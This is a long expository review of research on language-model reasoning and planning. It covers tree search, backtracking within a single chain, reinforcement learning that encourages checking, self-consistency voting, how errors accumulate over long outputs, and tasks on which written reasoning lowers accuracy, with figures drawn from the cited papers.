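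Yao and colleagues used backtracking when they turned to small crosswords with five words across and five down. Their program used depth-first search, filling in the most promising word and going back to try something else when GPT-4 judged that a remaining clue had become impossible. Chain-of-thought prompting got 15.6% of the words right, while the tree search got 60% and fully solved 4 of the 20 puzzles. Without backtracking, the search got 20% of the words right, but it also stopped after 20 steps, while the full search could take 100, so the loss of backtracking may not explain the whole difference. The full search also sometimes abandoned a correct grid because GPT-4 did not recognise a rare word such as "agend".

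On ordinary word problems the tree made little difference. GPT-4 scored 86% on a sample of GSM8K with a chain and 90% with a tree. Kang, Zhao and colleagues explain why in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs* (2024). They examined 50 GSM8K problems and found that a simple rule solves 49 of them: find an equation with only one unknown, solve it, and repeat. A solver who follows this rule never has to undo a step. Nobody has a comparably simple rule for choosing the first step in the Game of 24, so the solver has to try different ones. A computer can easily try every possibility, because there are at most 3,888 ways to carry out the three steps, so the game is interesting only as a test of how language models handle choices.

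### When the best-looking step is a trap

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, turn the charge into a general argument. They describe step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, meaning that in each state s the model takes the action a with the highest immediate score û:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat{u}(s, a)$$

A policy that chooses each action by a local score can provably do arbitrarily badly. If action a scores higher than action b, the policy chooses a. One can then construct a problem in which a leads to no reward and b leads to a reward as large as one likes.

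Beam search keeps several candidates at each step, but this does not remove the problem if it ranks them by the same scores. However wide the beam, a task can have enough higher-scoring dead ends to push out the right first step immediately. In some tasks, every policy of this kind fails, while a planner that looks just one step ahead at the real consequences finds the best solution.

These are worst-case results for problems designed to exploit the score. The trap would not work if the score already reflected later outcomes, as a well-trained model's might. A planner with limited lookahead can also be trapped when the reward comes just beyond that limit. Experiments are needed to show how often models fall into such traps in practice.

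Wang and colleagues tested models, mostly the small Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that require following several links through a database of facts. They identified traps, first links that scored well but led to a bad part of the database. Their search method, FLARE, simulates routes up to three links ahead, has the model compare them, and uses the results to score the first link of each route. It then takes one step and plans again from there.

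| Method | Chose the trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The methods performed differently because of the first link they chose. When the researchers forced the right first link, all the methods they compared did equally well, and when they forced the trap, all of them failed.

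The argument is weakest in connecting this policy to a chain of thought. In the experiments, the software made the model choose one link at a time from a set of scored options. A model that writes freely can weigh several options in its text before choosing, and reasoning models are trained in ways that encourage this. One of the paper's own results gives this some support. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent that was only prompted to alternate reasoning and action succeeded 61.3% of the time. FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A model trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without any outside search.

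### Models that propose and programs that check

Tree of Thoughts still relies on the language model to judge its own work. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether that reliance is justified. They gave GPT-4 the same 100 games of 24 and had it criticise and revise its own complete answers for up to 15 rounds. Its score fell from 5% to 3%. When a program checked the answers instead and gave GPT-4 the value of its expression, the score rose to 38%.

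Most of the benefit, though, came from making many guesses and checking them reliably, rather than from the criticism. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times with no feedback, and let the program stop at the first correct answer, accuracy was 42%. As a judge, GPT-4 accepted 10.4% of the wrong expressions and rejected 20.7% of the right ones.

This seems to conflict with the 74% that GPT-4 achieved when it rated its own steps in a tree. A likely explanation is that rating mistakes do less harm in the tree. When GPT-4 judges a finished answer, a wrong verdict can mean rejecting a correct solution. In the tree it only has to rank partial solutions roughly, and if it discards a good one, others may survive. Yao and colleagues found that the tree still worked with fairly poor ratings. It solved 64% of the games when GPT-4 proposed steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 rated them,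 but 31% with the roles reversed, so good proposals mattered more than good ratings.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, draw a stricter conclusion. They regard Tree of Thoughts as little more than a way of varying the prompt, which its designers have to set up by hand for each kind of problem. In their own proposal, LLM-Modulo, the language model suggests complete plans and outside programs decide whether they are acceptable:

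1. The model reads the problem and drafts a plan.
2. The model, or another program, translates the draft into the form that each checker needs.
3. Some checkers test whether the plan is correct, for instance whether each action is possible when its turn comes. Others assess matters of style or preference, and a language model may play this part.
4. If a correctness checker objects, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again.
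5. The loop ends when every correctness checker accepts the plan, or when a limit on the number of rounds is reached.

Any plan this loop produces is correct if the checkers describe the world correctly, a property called soundness. Completeness, the guarantee of finding a plan whenever one exists, depends on whether the language model ever proposes a correct one.

Kambhampati and colleagues had mixed results with LLM-Modulo, which pairs a language model with a checker. Within 15 rounds, GPT-4 with a checker solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of package-delivery problems. When they disguised the names of Blocksworld's actions and objects, it solved only about 10%, because GPT-4 rarely came up with a plausible plan for the checker to accept. On a set of travel-planning problems, the best prompting methods had managed 0.7% with GPT-3.5. LLM-Modulo did about six times as well, which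 is still a low score.

Kambhampati and colleagues concede that conventional planning programs solve problems like Blocksworld by themselves, with far less computation. They argue for LLM-Modulo because of problems that nobody has fully described in a formal language, such as planning a trip with a budget and a preference for varied sights. A language model can propose plans for these problems and help people write the checkers. Kambhampati and colleagues also claim that language models cannot plan by themselves. That claim dates from early 2024, before reasoning models, but the case for LLM-Modulo does not depend on it, since an outside check is useful even for a planner that is usually right.

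### The cost of searching outside the model

Yao and colleagues estimate that Tree of Thoughts needs 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens as a single chain. In the Game of 24, it used about 5,500 tokens and cost $0.74 per game, while 100 separate chains used 6,700 tokens and cost $0.47. With a similar amount of text, Tree of Thoughts solved 74% of the games, compared with 49% for the best of the 100 chains for each game, so its advantage did not come from length alone.

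Much of the expense is avoidable. Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026), in *Framework of Thoughts*, reran Tree of Thoughts on the same 100 games with GPT-4o, a cheaper model, and solved 63%. Each game took 782 seconds and cost 29.6 cents when the program made one call at a time. Running calls in parallel and reusing the answers to repeated calls cut this to 22 seconds and 16.1 cents. Adjusting settings such as the number of branches raised accuracy to 66%.

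The program can also use less computation by branching less. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) added a test at each step for whether alternatives are worth exploring. If they are not, the model continues the chain. On GSM8K and Math500, a harder set of mathematics problems, this cut tokens, model calls and running time by 75–85%, often with little or no loss of accuracy. Most steps in such problems evidently do not need a search, which fits Kang and colleagues' explanation.

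Deciding what to explore is itself difficult. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beyond Fixed Budgets* when they limited two tree methods to between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens per problem. One method estimates the value of a step by repeatedly following it to the end. With 3,000 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model, it produced no answer to 74% of the Math500 problems. The other method merges branches that look alike. It reached answers sooner but often ran out of branches, and it used only about 2,000 tokens however many it was allowed. Tree methods also sometimes do worse than a plain chain or self-consistency, and they often use a lot of computation on questions with clear answers, according to the survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025).

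Newer versions have done much better than the original on problems that suit a search. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that solved 100% of its games of 24. The method builds one tree forwards and another backwards, and uses an ordinary program to check where they meet.

Reasoning models scored respectably on the game without an outside program. In *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76% of the games, OpenAI's o3 54% and DeepSeek-R1 47%. On the harder half, they solved 65%, 22% and 32%, respectively. The games differed from those Yao and colleagues used, so these scores are not exactly comparable with GPT-4's 4.0%.

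*SEER* (2025), which applies tree search to writing computer code, sets out the trade-off between an outside search and a long chain that revises itself. An outside search can check each step as it goes but needs something to score the steps. A self-revising chain works on a wider range of problems without a scorer, though it may run too long. Developers can also combine the two by running the outside search during training and using its records to teach the model to write out its own search within a single chain.

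## The view that one chain can contain its own search

Although a model cannot erase a bad step, it can write that the step failed, copy out the earlier state and continue from there.

Suppose a model has to make 22 from 3, 5 and 7, using each number once. It could write the left-hand column below as one continuous text:

| Text | Part of the search |
|---|---|
| The numbers are 3, 5 and 7. The target is 22. | Starting state and goal |
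| Try 3 + 5 = 8, which leaves 7 and 8. | First branch |
| 8 + 7 = 15, 8 − 7 = 1, 8 × 7 = 56, and 8 ÷ 7 is not whole. None is 22, so this fails. | Dead end |
| Go back to 3, 5 and 7. | Backtracking |
| Try 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves 7 and 15. | New branch |
| 15 + 7 = 22. Target reached. | Check against the goal |

In symbols, let s₀ be the starting state, aᵢ the action at step i, and T the rule that gives the state after an action. Then

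$$s_i = T(s_j, a_i), \qquad 0 \le j < i$$

In an ordinary chain, j is always i − 1. In a chain that contains a search, j can point to any earlier state. The text is still a single sequence, but the search it records can branch.

Searching within a single chain answers the objection that chains are too local, but only if the model can do the work that Tree of Thoughts gives to a separate program. The model has to recognise dead ends, remember which branches it has tried and choose where to return.

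### Learning from written searches

Most training text shows finished solutions without the wrong turns that came before them. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn to search from text that included them in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. They used Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. With four numbers, a player has 24 possible first steps, then 12, then 4, or 1,152 sequences in all.

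The researchers ran 12 search strategies, all variants of breadth-first and depth-first search, on 500,000 problems and recorded each search as a text trace. One trace, for the problem of making 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, lists 5 first steps and 25 second steps before reaching the target through 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. Only 57% of the traces reached their target.

They trained one transformer with 250 million parameters on these traces and another on correct solutions alone. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on traces solved 51.3% of the problems and the model trained on solutions solved 25.7%, even though the traces included only about 285,000 correct solutions and the other training set had 500,000. The trace model did slightly worse than the search programs, which had the advantage of exact arithmetic. The model had to work out every equation itself and made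 about two arithmetic mistakes per search.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further on its own successful searches, and separately with reinforcement learning. Each method added 5 or 6 percentage points. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training problems whose original trace had failed. Another of the 12 strategies might have solved some of those, so problems that none of the 12 had solved are a better test. The models solved about 4% of them.

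*Stream of Search* also gave models a skill that their training data did not directly contain. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) started the model partway through a correct solution, which its training had never done. The model could continue the search, and it succeeded more often when it was given more of the solution.

### Backtracking compared with many separate attempts

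The comparison in *Stream of Search* was uneven, because the trace model could try dozens of branches while the other model wrote one short solution. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) gave both approaches the same amount of computation. Its backtracking model learned from depth-first search traces and wrote one long chain. Its direct model learned only from correct solutions and made many separate attempts, succeeding if any one of them was correct. Doubling the length of a chain more than doubles the computation, because the model refers back to all the earlier tokens when it generates each new one.

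On Countdown, the separate attempts won at every level of computation. On hard Sudoku puzzles, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in, backtracking won. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to depth, meaning the number of steps in a solution. Some rough arithmetic shows why depth matters. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a three-step Countdown solution with probability

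$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

but fills 60 Sudoku cells with probability

$$0.9^{60} \approx 0.002$$

A separate attempt has to start again from the beginning after any mistake, while backtracking can keep the correct steps that came before it.

Backtracking also did badly on Countdown because the model had copied an inefficient search. The backtracking model struggled with the problems on which the search program made many mistakes, while the direct model needed no more than ten attempts for most of the problems it could solve. Making the backtracking model larger did not help, but leaving one step out of each search trace improved its results, apparently because the model could work out that step without writing it. With the shortened traces, it did about as well as the direct model did with separate attempts.

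These models were tiny, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku, and were trained from scratch. The test also favours separate attempts in one respect, because it assumes that a correct solution can be recognised among many wrong ones. That is easy in both puzzles but not in most other planning.

### How rewards for answers produce backtracking

A model that imitates search traces tends to repeat their faults, but reinforcement learning on final answers weakens this tendency. After Qin and colleagues applied it to their Countdown models, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the test problems, although the program that wrote its training traces had solved only 57%. The model had trained on the same problems as before but now searched differently. The direct model also improved, to just over 40% on a single attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra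 ones no longer helped much.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 both owe their long chains to such training. DeepSeek's version compares the rewards within each group of responses to the same question. If response i has reward rᵢ, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes the tokens of responses with positive scores more likely and those of responses with negative scores less likely. If 4 of 16 responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each right one scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

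This rule favours any habit that leads to right answers, even though it doesn't refer to backtracking. Suppose 20% of a model's chains backtrack, and 40% of these are right, while 20% of the others are. Then 8% of all chains backtrack and are right, and 16% are right without backtracking. A third of the rewarded chains therefore backtrack, compared with a fifth of all chains, so training makes backtracking more common. The same argument applies to checking a result before giving the answer.

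The method gives every token in a chain the same credit. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, point out that this hides which steps led to success or failure. In their alternative, the model identifies the first faulty step in a failed chain, and the training program returns to the point just before it and samples several new continuations. Only the new continuations affect the training. On programming problems, the model learned two to three times as fast this way as with the standard method.

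### Whether the base model already had these habits

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the sampled chains, so the starting model matters. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%.

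The researchers looked for four habits in the models' text: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which still rarely backtracked.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, they first trained Llama briefly on Countdown solutions that showed those habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when all the example solutions ended in wrong answers, so it had not simply learned how to solve the puzzles. Longer text alone was not enough, since Llama stayed at 30–35% when the examples contained only filler of the same length.

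The habits can also come from ordinary training text, although even mathematical web pages seldom contain much checking or backtracking. The researchers selected pages that did, had another model rewrite them as questions with worked-out reasoning, and trained Llama on the results. Llama then improved as much as Qwen, while a version trained on pages without the habits improved little.

Reinforcement learning therefore worked at least partly by strengthening habits Qwen already had, while Llama needed extra training to acquire them. Both models are small and the test was a single game, so the result does not settle how much of DeepSeek-R1's backtracking was already present in its much larger base model.

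Written habits are also an imperfect measure of search. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another, so a count of explicit checks would miss some of its search.

### Counting changes of direction

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined chains for 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro count several behaviours in each chain, including backtracking and changes of approach. On a sample of 80 chains, its backtracking counts agreed closely with a human reader's.

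Chains with more than one change of approach were 21 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. The difference was 38 points between QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, and its ordinary counterpart. Both figures are adjusted for chain length, since a longer chain has more room for every kind of behaviour.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found a similar pattern in five smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Their responses averaged 27.6 sentences, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models, and backtracking made up a larger share of those sentences.

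Kim and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement-learning experiment with Qwen-2.5-3B, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Accuracy on Countdown rose from near zero to about 58%, and checking and backtracking increased along with it.

More backtracking might accompany better answers without causing them. To test this, the researchers strengthened an internal feature of a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs while it was writing. The feature is usually active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Accuracy on Countdown rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and each chain contained on average about six more checks and one more instance of backtracking.

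This shows that altering the feature affects accuracy, but it does not isolate the effect of backtracking. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the four habits did not account for most of the gain, and the part they did account for came from checking, setting subgoals and working backwards. In the published example, the altered chain was far longer than the normal one and tried many combinations before finding (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75, so some of the improvement may come from making more attempts.

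### Systematic search or wandering

A chain can backtrack often and still search badly. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) argues that reasoning models wander, overlooking promising candidates, inventing invalid ones and returning to ones they have already explored. Wandering may be good enough when there are few possibilities, but the paper argues that performance falls exponentially as problems grow. If a search permanently overlooks the right branch 5% of the time at each level, it gets through 10 levels about 60% of the time but through 50 levels only about 8%.

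The Game of 24 provides some evidence for this charge. In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), o1 solved 73% of an easier set of games and 27% of a harder one without an outside search program. Its arithmetic was correct, but it often missed a solution and wrongly concluded that none existed. A systematic search could not make that mistake, because it would check every possibility before giving up. Three other reasoning models, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3, did not do much better on the harder games, and some models got stuck in seemingly endless chains.

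Gemini 2.5 Pro did better later in 2025, in the games from *A Fragile Number Sense*. The reasoning models in that test also broke the rules and miscalculated less often than earlier models, but they still had difficulty with trial and error. These scores are from 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

A long chain is a poor sign of a good search. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), correct chains from DeepSeek-R1 and two other families of reasoning models tend to be shorter than incorrect ones. This is partly expected, since a model can stop once it has found the answer but keeps going if it hasn't. But DeepSeek-R1 also wrote very long chains for simple tasks.

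More search does seem to help when the model and the task stay the same. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the branches that models explored while playing a game. Models that explored more branches tended to win more often. The reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B had larger search trees and won more games at its high effort setting than at its medium one. The paper treats this as evidence that search causes the improvement, but the higher setting gives the model more tokens for every kind of reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of search. The paper also describes the models' planning as short-sighted.

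### What training supplies and what a prompt can add

The strongest results for search within a chain come from changing the model rather than the prompt. The models in *Stream of Search* learned from search traces, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were trained with reinforcement learning, and Llama needed extra training before reinforcement learning could help it much. These results show that a model can search while writing one token at a time, but not that adding "Let's think step by step" makes a model search if its training hasn't already led it to do so.

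Worked examples can sometimes lead a model to search within a single chain. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) used prompts with examples of a depth-first search for the Game of 24, written out until it reached the answer. In its tests, ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did much worse on the game than methods that search. Saparov and He had seen no clear gain from similar examples in their logic puzzles, so the benefit probably depends on the model and the task. Even on the Game of 24, the model sometimes ran out of tokens before it found a solution, or found one and kept searching without giving it as the answer.

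## When written steps lower the error rate and when they raise it

A chain that searches is longer than one that goes straight to an answer, and each extra step adds a chance of error. Whether written steps reduce errors overall depends a good deal on the task. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published evidence and found large gains on mathematics and formal logic but very small ones elsewhere.

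### Where the gains are

"To CoT or not to CoT?" compares the accuracy of language models with and without written steps, using results from earlier papers. A keyword search of all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing left 516, and 110 of these had tested the same model on the same questions both ways, in 1,218 separate comparisons. Written steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, such as sorting words, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

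Published results can be selective, but Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 14 models themselves on 20 sets of questions. These are the averages without worked examples:

| Type of question | Direct answering | Zero-shot chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% |
| Symbols and formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Harder reasoning in everyday language | 58.3% | 60.3% |
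| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% |

Even on knowledge questions, the gain was mostly in mathematics. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Written steps can also lower accuracy on commonsense questions. When Kojima and colleagues tried a step-by-step cue on one set of these questions in 2022, a GPT-3 model's score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, and some chains did not narrow the options to one.

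Exceptions included a set of murder mysteries in which the culprit must have a motive, the means and an opportunity. Written steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these from 70.8% to 87.6%. The stories are in ordinary language, but solving them requires checking several facts against a rule. Sprague and colleagues also asked models to plan a long written answer before giving it, and had another model grade only the answer. The average improvement was mild. The share of good answers rose from 79.3% to 91.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell from 69.9% to 46.2% for the small Qwen 2 7B.

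A later test suggests that the cue matters less as models improve. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 198 graduate-level science questions, repeating each question 25 times per model. "Think step by step" raised the average scores of five ordinary chat models by 4.4 to 13.5 points compared with asking for a direct answer. Among reasoning models, scores rose 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini but fell 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and responses took 20–80% longer. These small changes fit OpenAI's advice against using the cue with reasoning models.

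The steps also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right all 25 times fell by 17.2 points. A small risk per attempt is enough to cause this. If a model would always get an easy question right directly, but makes a slip in 2% of its chains, it gets all 25 attempts right with probability

$$0.98^{25} \approx 0.60$$

Some recent models let users switch the long chain on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) made this comparison with the Qwen3 family on simple mathematics. The chain helped most in models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters, presumably because larger ones could solve such problems without it. In 2022, by contrast, written steps had made models of that size worse.

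### Setting up a problem and working it out

To find out what the steps contribute, Sprague and colleagues split each problem into setting up the calculation, which they call planning, and carrying it out. In one problem, Courtney counts 48 people and Kelly says this is 20% too high. Setting up the calculation means writing 48 ÷ 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40.

In one study, models wrote a problem's set-up as a short computer program. The model then answered directly, worked through the program in written steps, or passed it to software that ran it. For many models and tasks, writing the program and then answering directly gave less than half the benefit of a chain of thought. Working through the program in steps was much better, and running it was usually best. The same comparison on logic puzzles, with an automated theorem prover in place of the program, led to the same conclusion.

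On these tasks, a chain of thought helps mainly by keeping track of intermediate results, which is the simplest activity that people call planning. The experiments did not include long planning problems like those in Blocksworld, so they do not show whether written steps help a model choose actions.

### The errors that remain

Wei and colleagues read chains that the largest LaMDA model had written for GSM8K problems. Of 50 chains with right answers, 48 were sound and two had reached the answer by luck. Of 50 chains with wrong answers, 46% had almost correct reasoning, with a miscalculation, a misplaced number or one missing step. The reasoning in the other 54% was incoherent or based on a misreading of the problem.

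LaMDA solved only 14.3% of the problems, so these errors account for most of its attempts. If the sample is representative, repairing every minor slip would raise the score to about

$$0.143 + 0.857 \times 0.46 \approx 0.54$$

A calculator would fix only some of the slips, and would not help with the remaining 46% of problems, where the model misread the question or lost track of its reasoning. These chains come from a 2022 model, and many newer models solve such problems easily. The distinction still matters because the two kinds of error need different fixes.

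### How errors add up over a long text

A common objection to autoregressive generation is that small errors accumulate. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, put it in a minimal form. Suppose that only one response is right and that, as long as the text so far is right, the model gets the next token wrong with probability e. A response of L tokens is then fully right with probability

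$$P(\text{all right}) = (1 - e)^L$$

With e = 0.01 and L = 200, this gives 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 1,000 tokens it would be about 0.004%.

The formula does not require errors to be independent, though people often object that they aren't. Because e is the error rate when everything so far is right, what happens after the first error doesn't affect the result. The formula's other assumptions are more doubtful.

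One is that the error rate is the same everywhere. Suppose instead that a model never errs on half of the questions and has an error rate of 2% per token on the other half. The average is still 1%, but the share of fully correct responses is now

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.98^{200} \approx 0.51$$

The formula also counts any departure from a single correct text as an error. But a model can correctly write either "3 + 2 = 5" or "2 more makes 5", and many tokens in a chain are connecting words that could change without harm. If only the 10 tokens that state a result can be wrong, each with a 1% chance, the chance of a fully correct chain is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

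The assumption that matters most for reasoning models is that nothing ever gets corrected. Suppose the model notices and repairs a fraction c of its errors. The probability becomes roughly

$$\bigl(1 - e(1 - c)\bigr)^L$$

If c is 0.9, a 200-token response ends up right 82% of the time instead of 13%. Checking takes extra tokens, which can also contain errors, but even if it doubled the length, the response would be right 67% of the time. Accuracy still falls as the text gets longer, but much more slowly. Bachmann and Nagarajan similarly argue that the formula describes a failure to carry out a plan, and that checking for errors and backtracking might still recover a good plan from the same model.

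The formula also says nothing about the alternative. Direct answering avoids a long text by making one large jump, which may be much riskier than any single step. If a problem takes n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and its accuracy without steps is d, then writing them out helps when

$$p^n > d$$

PaLM answered 17.9% of GSM8K problems correctly without written steps. If it had the same chance of answering a five-step problem directly, a written chain would do better as long as each step was right more than about 71% of the time. The same comparison helps explain why written steps did not help GPT-3 on one-step problems, where it was already right about nine times in ten. Results on planning problems show that long chains can fail even when each step is very reliable.

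### Mistakes that later steps defend

Correction only works if the model contradicts what it has written. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often supported what they had written instead. The researchers asked 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

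The models nearly always answered "Yes" or "No" first and then explained. GPT-4, for example, wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745. That product is 9685, and when asked separately, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677. In new conversations, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims, and ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own. The models could identify most of these claims as false but still produced them when justifying an answer they had already given.

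GPT-4 got only 16.6% of the questions right, but this figure exaggerates its weakness. The correct answer was yes for every question about primes and no for all the others, so habitually guessing the opposite would be enough to produce a very low score. The separate checks are better evidence because they compare the model with itself.

Adding "Let's think step by step" put the reasoning before the answer and removed most of the errors. The models got every senator question right, and got at most 10% of the prime-number questions and at most 30% of the flight questions wrong. But a mistake in one step could still lead to another. In one case ChatGPT listed three flights from city E when there were only two, then chose the one that did not exist. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it could identify as false when asked about it separately.

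An early mistake can therefore lower the chance of later correction, which the formula above treats as constant. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples of acknowledging a mistake and then correcting it. Reinforcement learning has since made this behaviour much more common in reasoning models.

### Why voting helps, and when it fails

Self-consistency deals with the problem differently, by starting again from the question each time. The new chain does not contain the earlier mistake, so it has no reason to defend it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method. They sampled 40 chains per question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and kept the most common answer:

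$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here aᵢ is the answer of chain i, m is the number of chains, and the sum counts the votes for answer a.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" includes a problem about the distance between two stops on Henry's 60-mile bike ride, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When PaLM took the most probable token each time, it calculated 60 − 20 = 40 and left out the last 15 miles. One sampled chain wrote 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Correct chains can reach the same answer by different steps, but wrong chains tend to produce different answers.

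Voting can work even when most chains are wrong. For example, each chain might have a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 10% chance of giving each of six wrong ones. Out of 40 chains, about 16 will then be right and about 4 will give each wrong answer, so the vote is almost always right.

The table shows PaLM's results on GSM8K, as Kojima and colleagues report them, and on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another:

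| Test | Direct answering | One chain | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, worked examples | 17.9% | 56.9% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K, cue | 12.5% | 43.0% | 70.1% |
| e-SNLI | 85.8% | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| RTE | 84.8% | 79.1% | 86.3% |

Wang and colleagues give almost the same figures for GSM8K, where voting raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% with worked examples and from 43.0% to 69.2% with the cue. On the other two tests, a single chain did worse than direct answering, but voting did better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to direct answering, which got only one attempt.

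Voting fails when the chains share a mistake. Suppose each chain still has a 40% chance of being right, but a 50% chance of giving the same wrong answer as the others. A vote of 40 chains is then right only about a quarter of the time, less often than a single chain, and adding more chains lowers the accuracy further. This happens if the wording of a problem suggests the same wrong first step every time.

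Voting across several chains also cannot help a model that hardly ever finds the right answer. On joining the last letters of four words, LaMDA scored 8.2% both with one chain and with a vote. UL2 stayed at the level of guessing when tracking a coin through four possible flips.

Voting across chains also requires answers that are easy to compare. Numbers are easy to compare, but two valid plans can contain different actions or put them in a different order, which splits the vote. A program that checks plans is more useful here because it can accept a valid plan that appears in only one chain.

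Generating forty chains takes about forty times as much computation as generating one, but Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 give most of the benefit. On GSM8K, the number of chains that agreed correlated closely with accuracy, so a divided vote is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

### Tasks on which thinking in words does harm

Some tasks suit words badly, whatever the length of the chain. Psychologists have found several on which people do worse when they have to explain their thinking. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six of these for language models. The results for GPT-4o show the range:

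| Task | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters follows a hidden pattern | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Recognise a face among similar ones | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn ten labels that include exceptions to a rule | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spot a contradiction between two statements | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judge the water level in a tilted glass | 38% | 40% |
| Choose the best of four apartments, with a clear winner | 80% | 87% |

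In the first task, the model saw 15 strings produced by a set of rules and had to decide whether a new string fitted them. People can often do this without being able to say what the rules are. Most of the other models also did worse with written steps, though usually by less than 10 points. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 94.0%, but the gap may not all be due to the reasoning because the models differ. Tree search raised GPT-4o's score only from 62.5% to 64.6%.

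Faces are hard to describe precisely. All the faces in a question had the same hair, eye colour and other listed features, so a written description left out what distinguished them. All six models scored lower when they used a chain of thought, although for one the drop was too small to be reliable. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found more broadly that written steps do little for tasks that depend on seeing, and sometimes make results worse.

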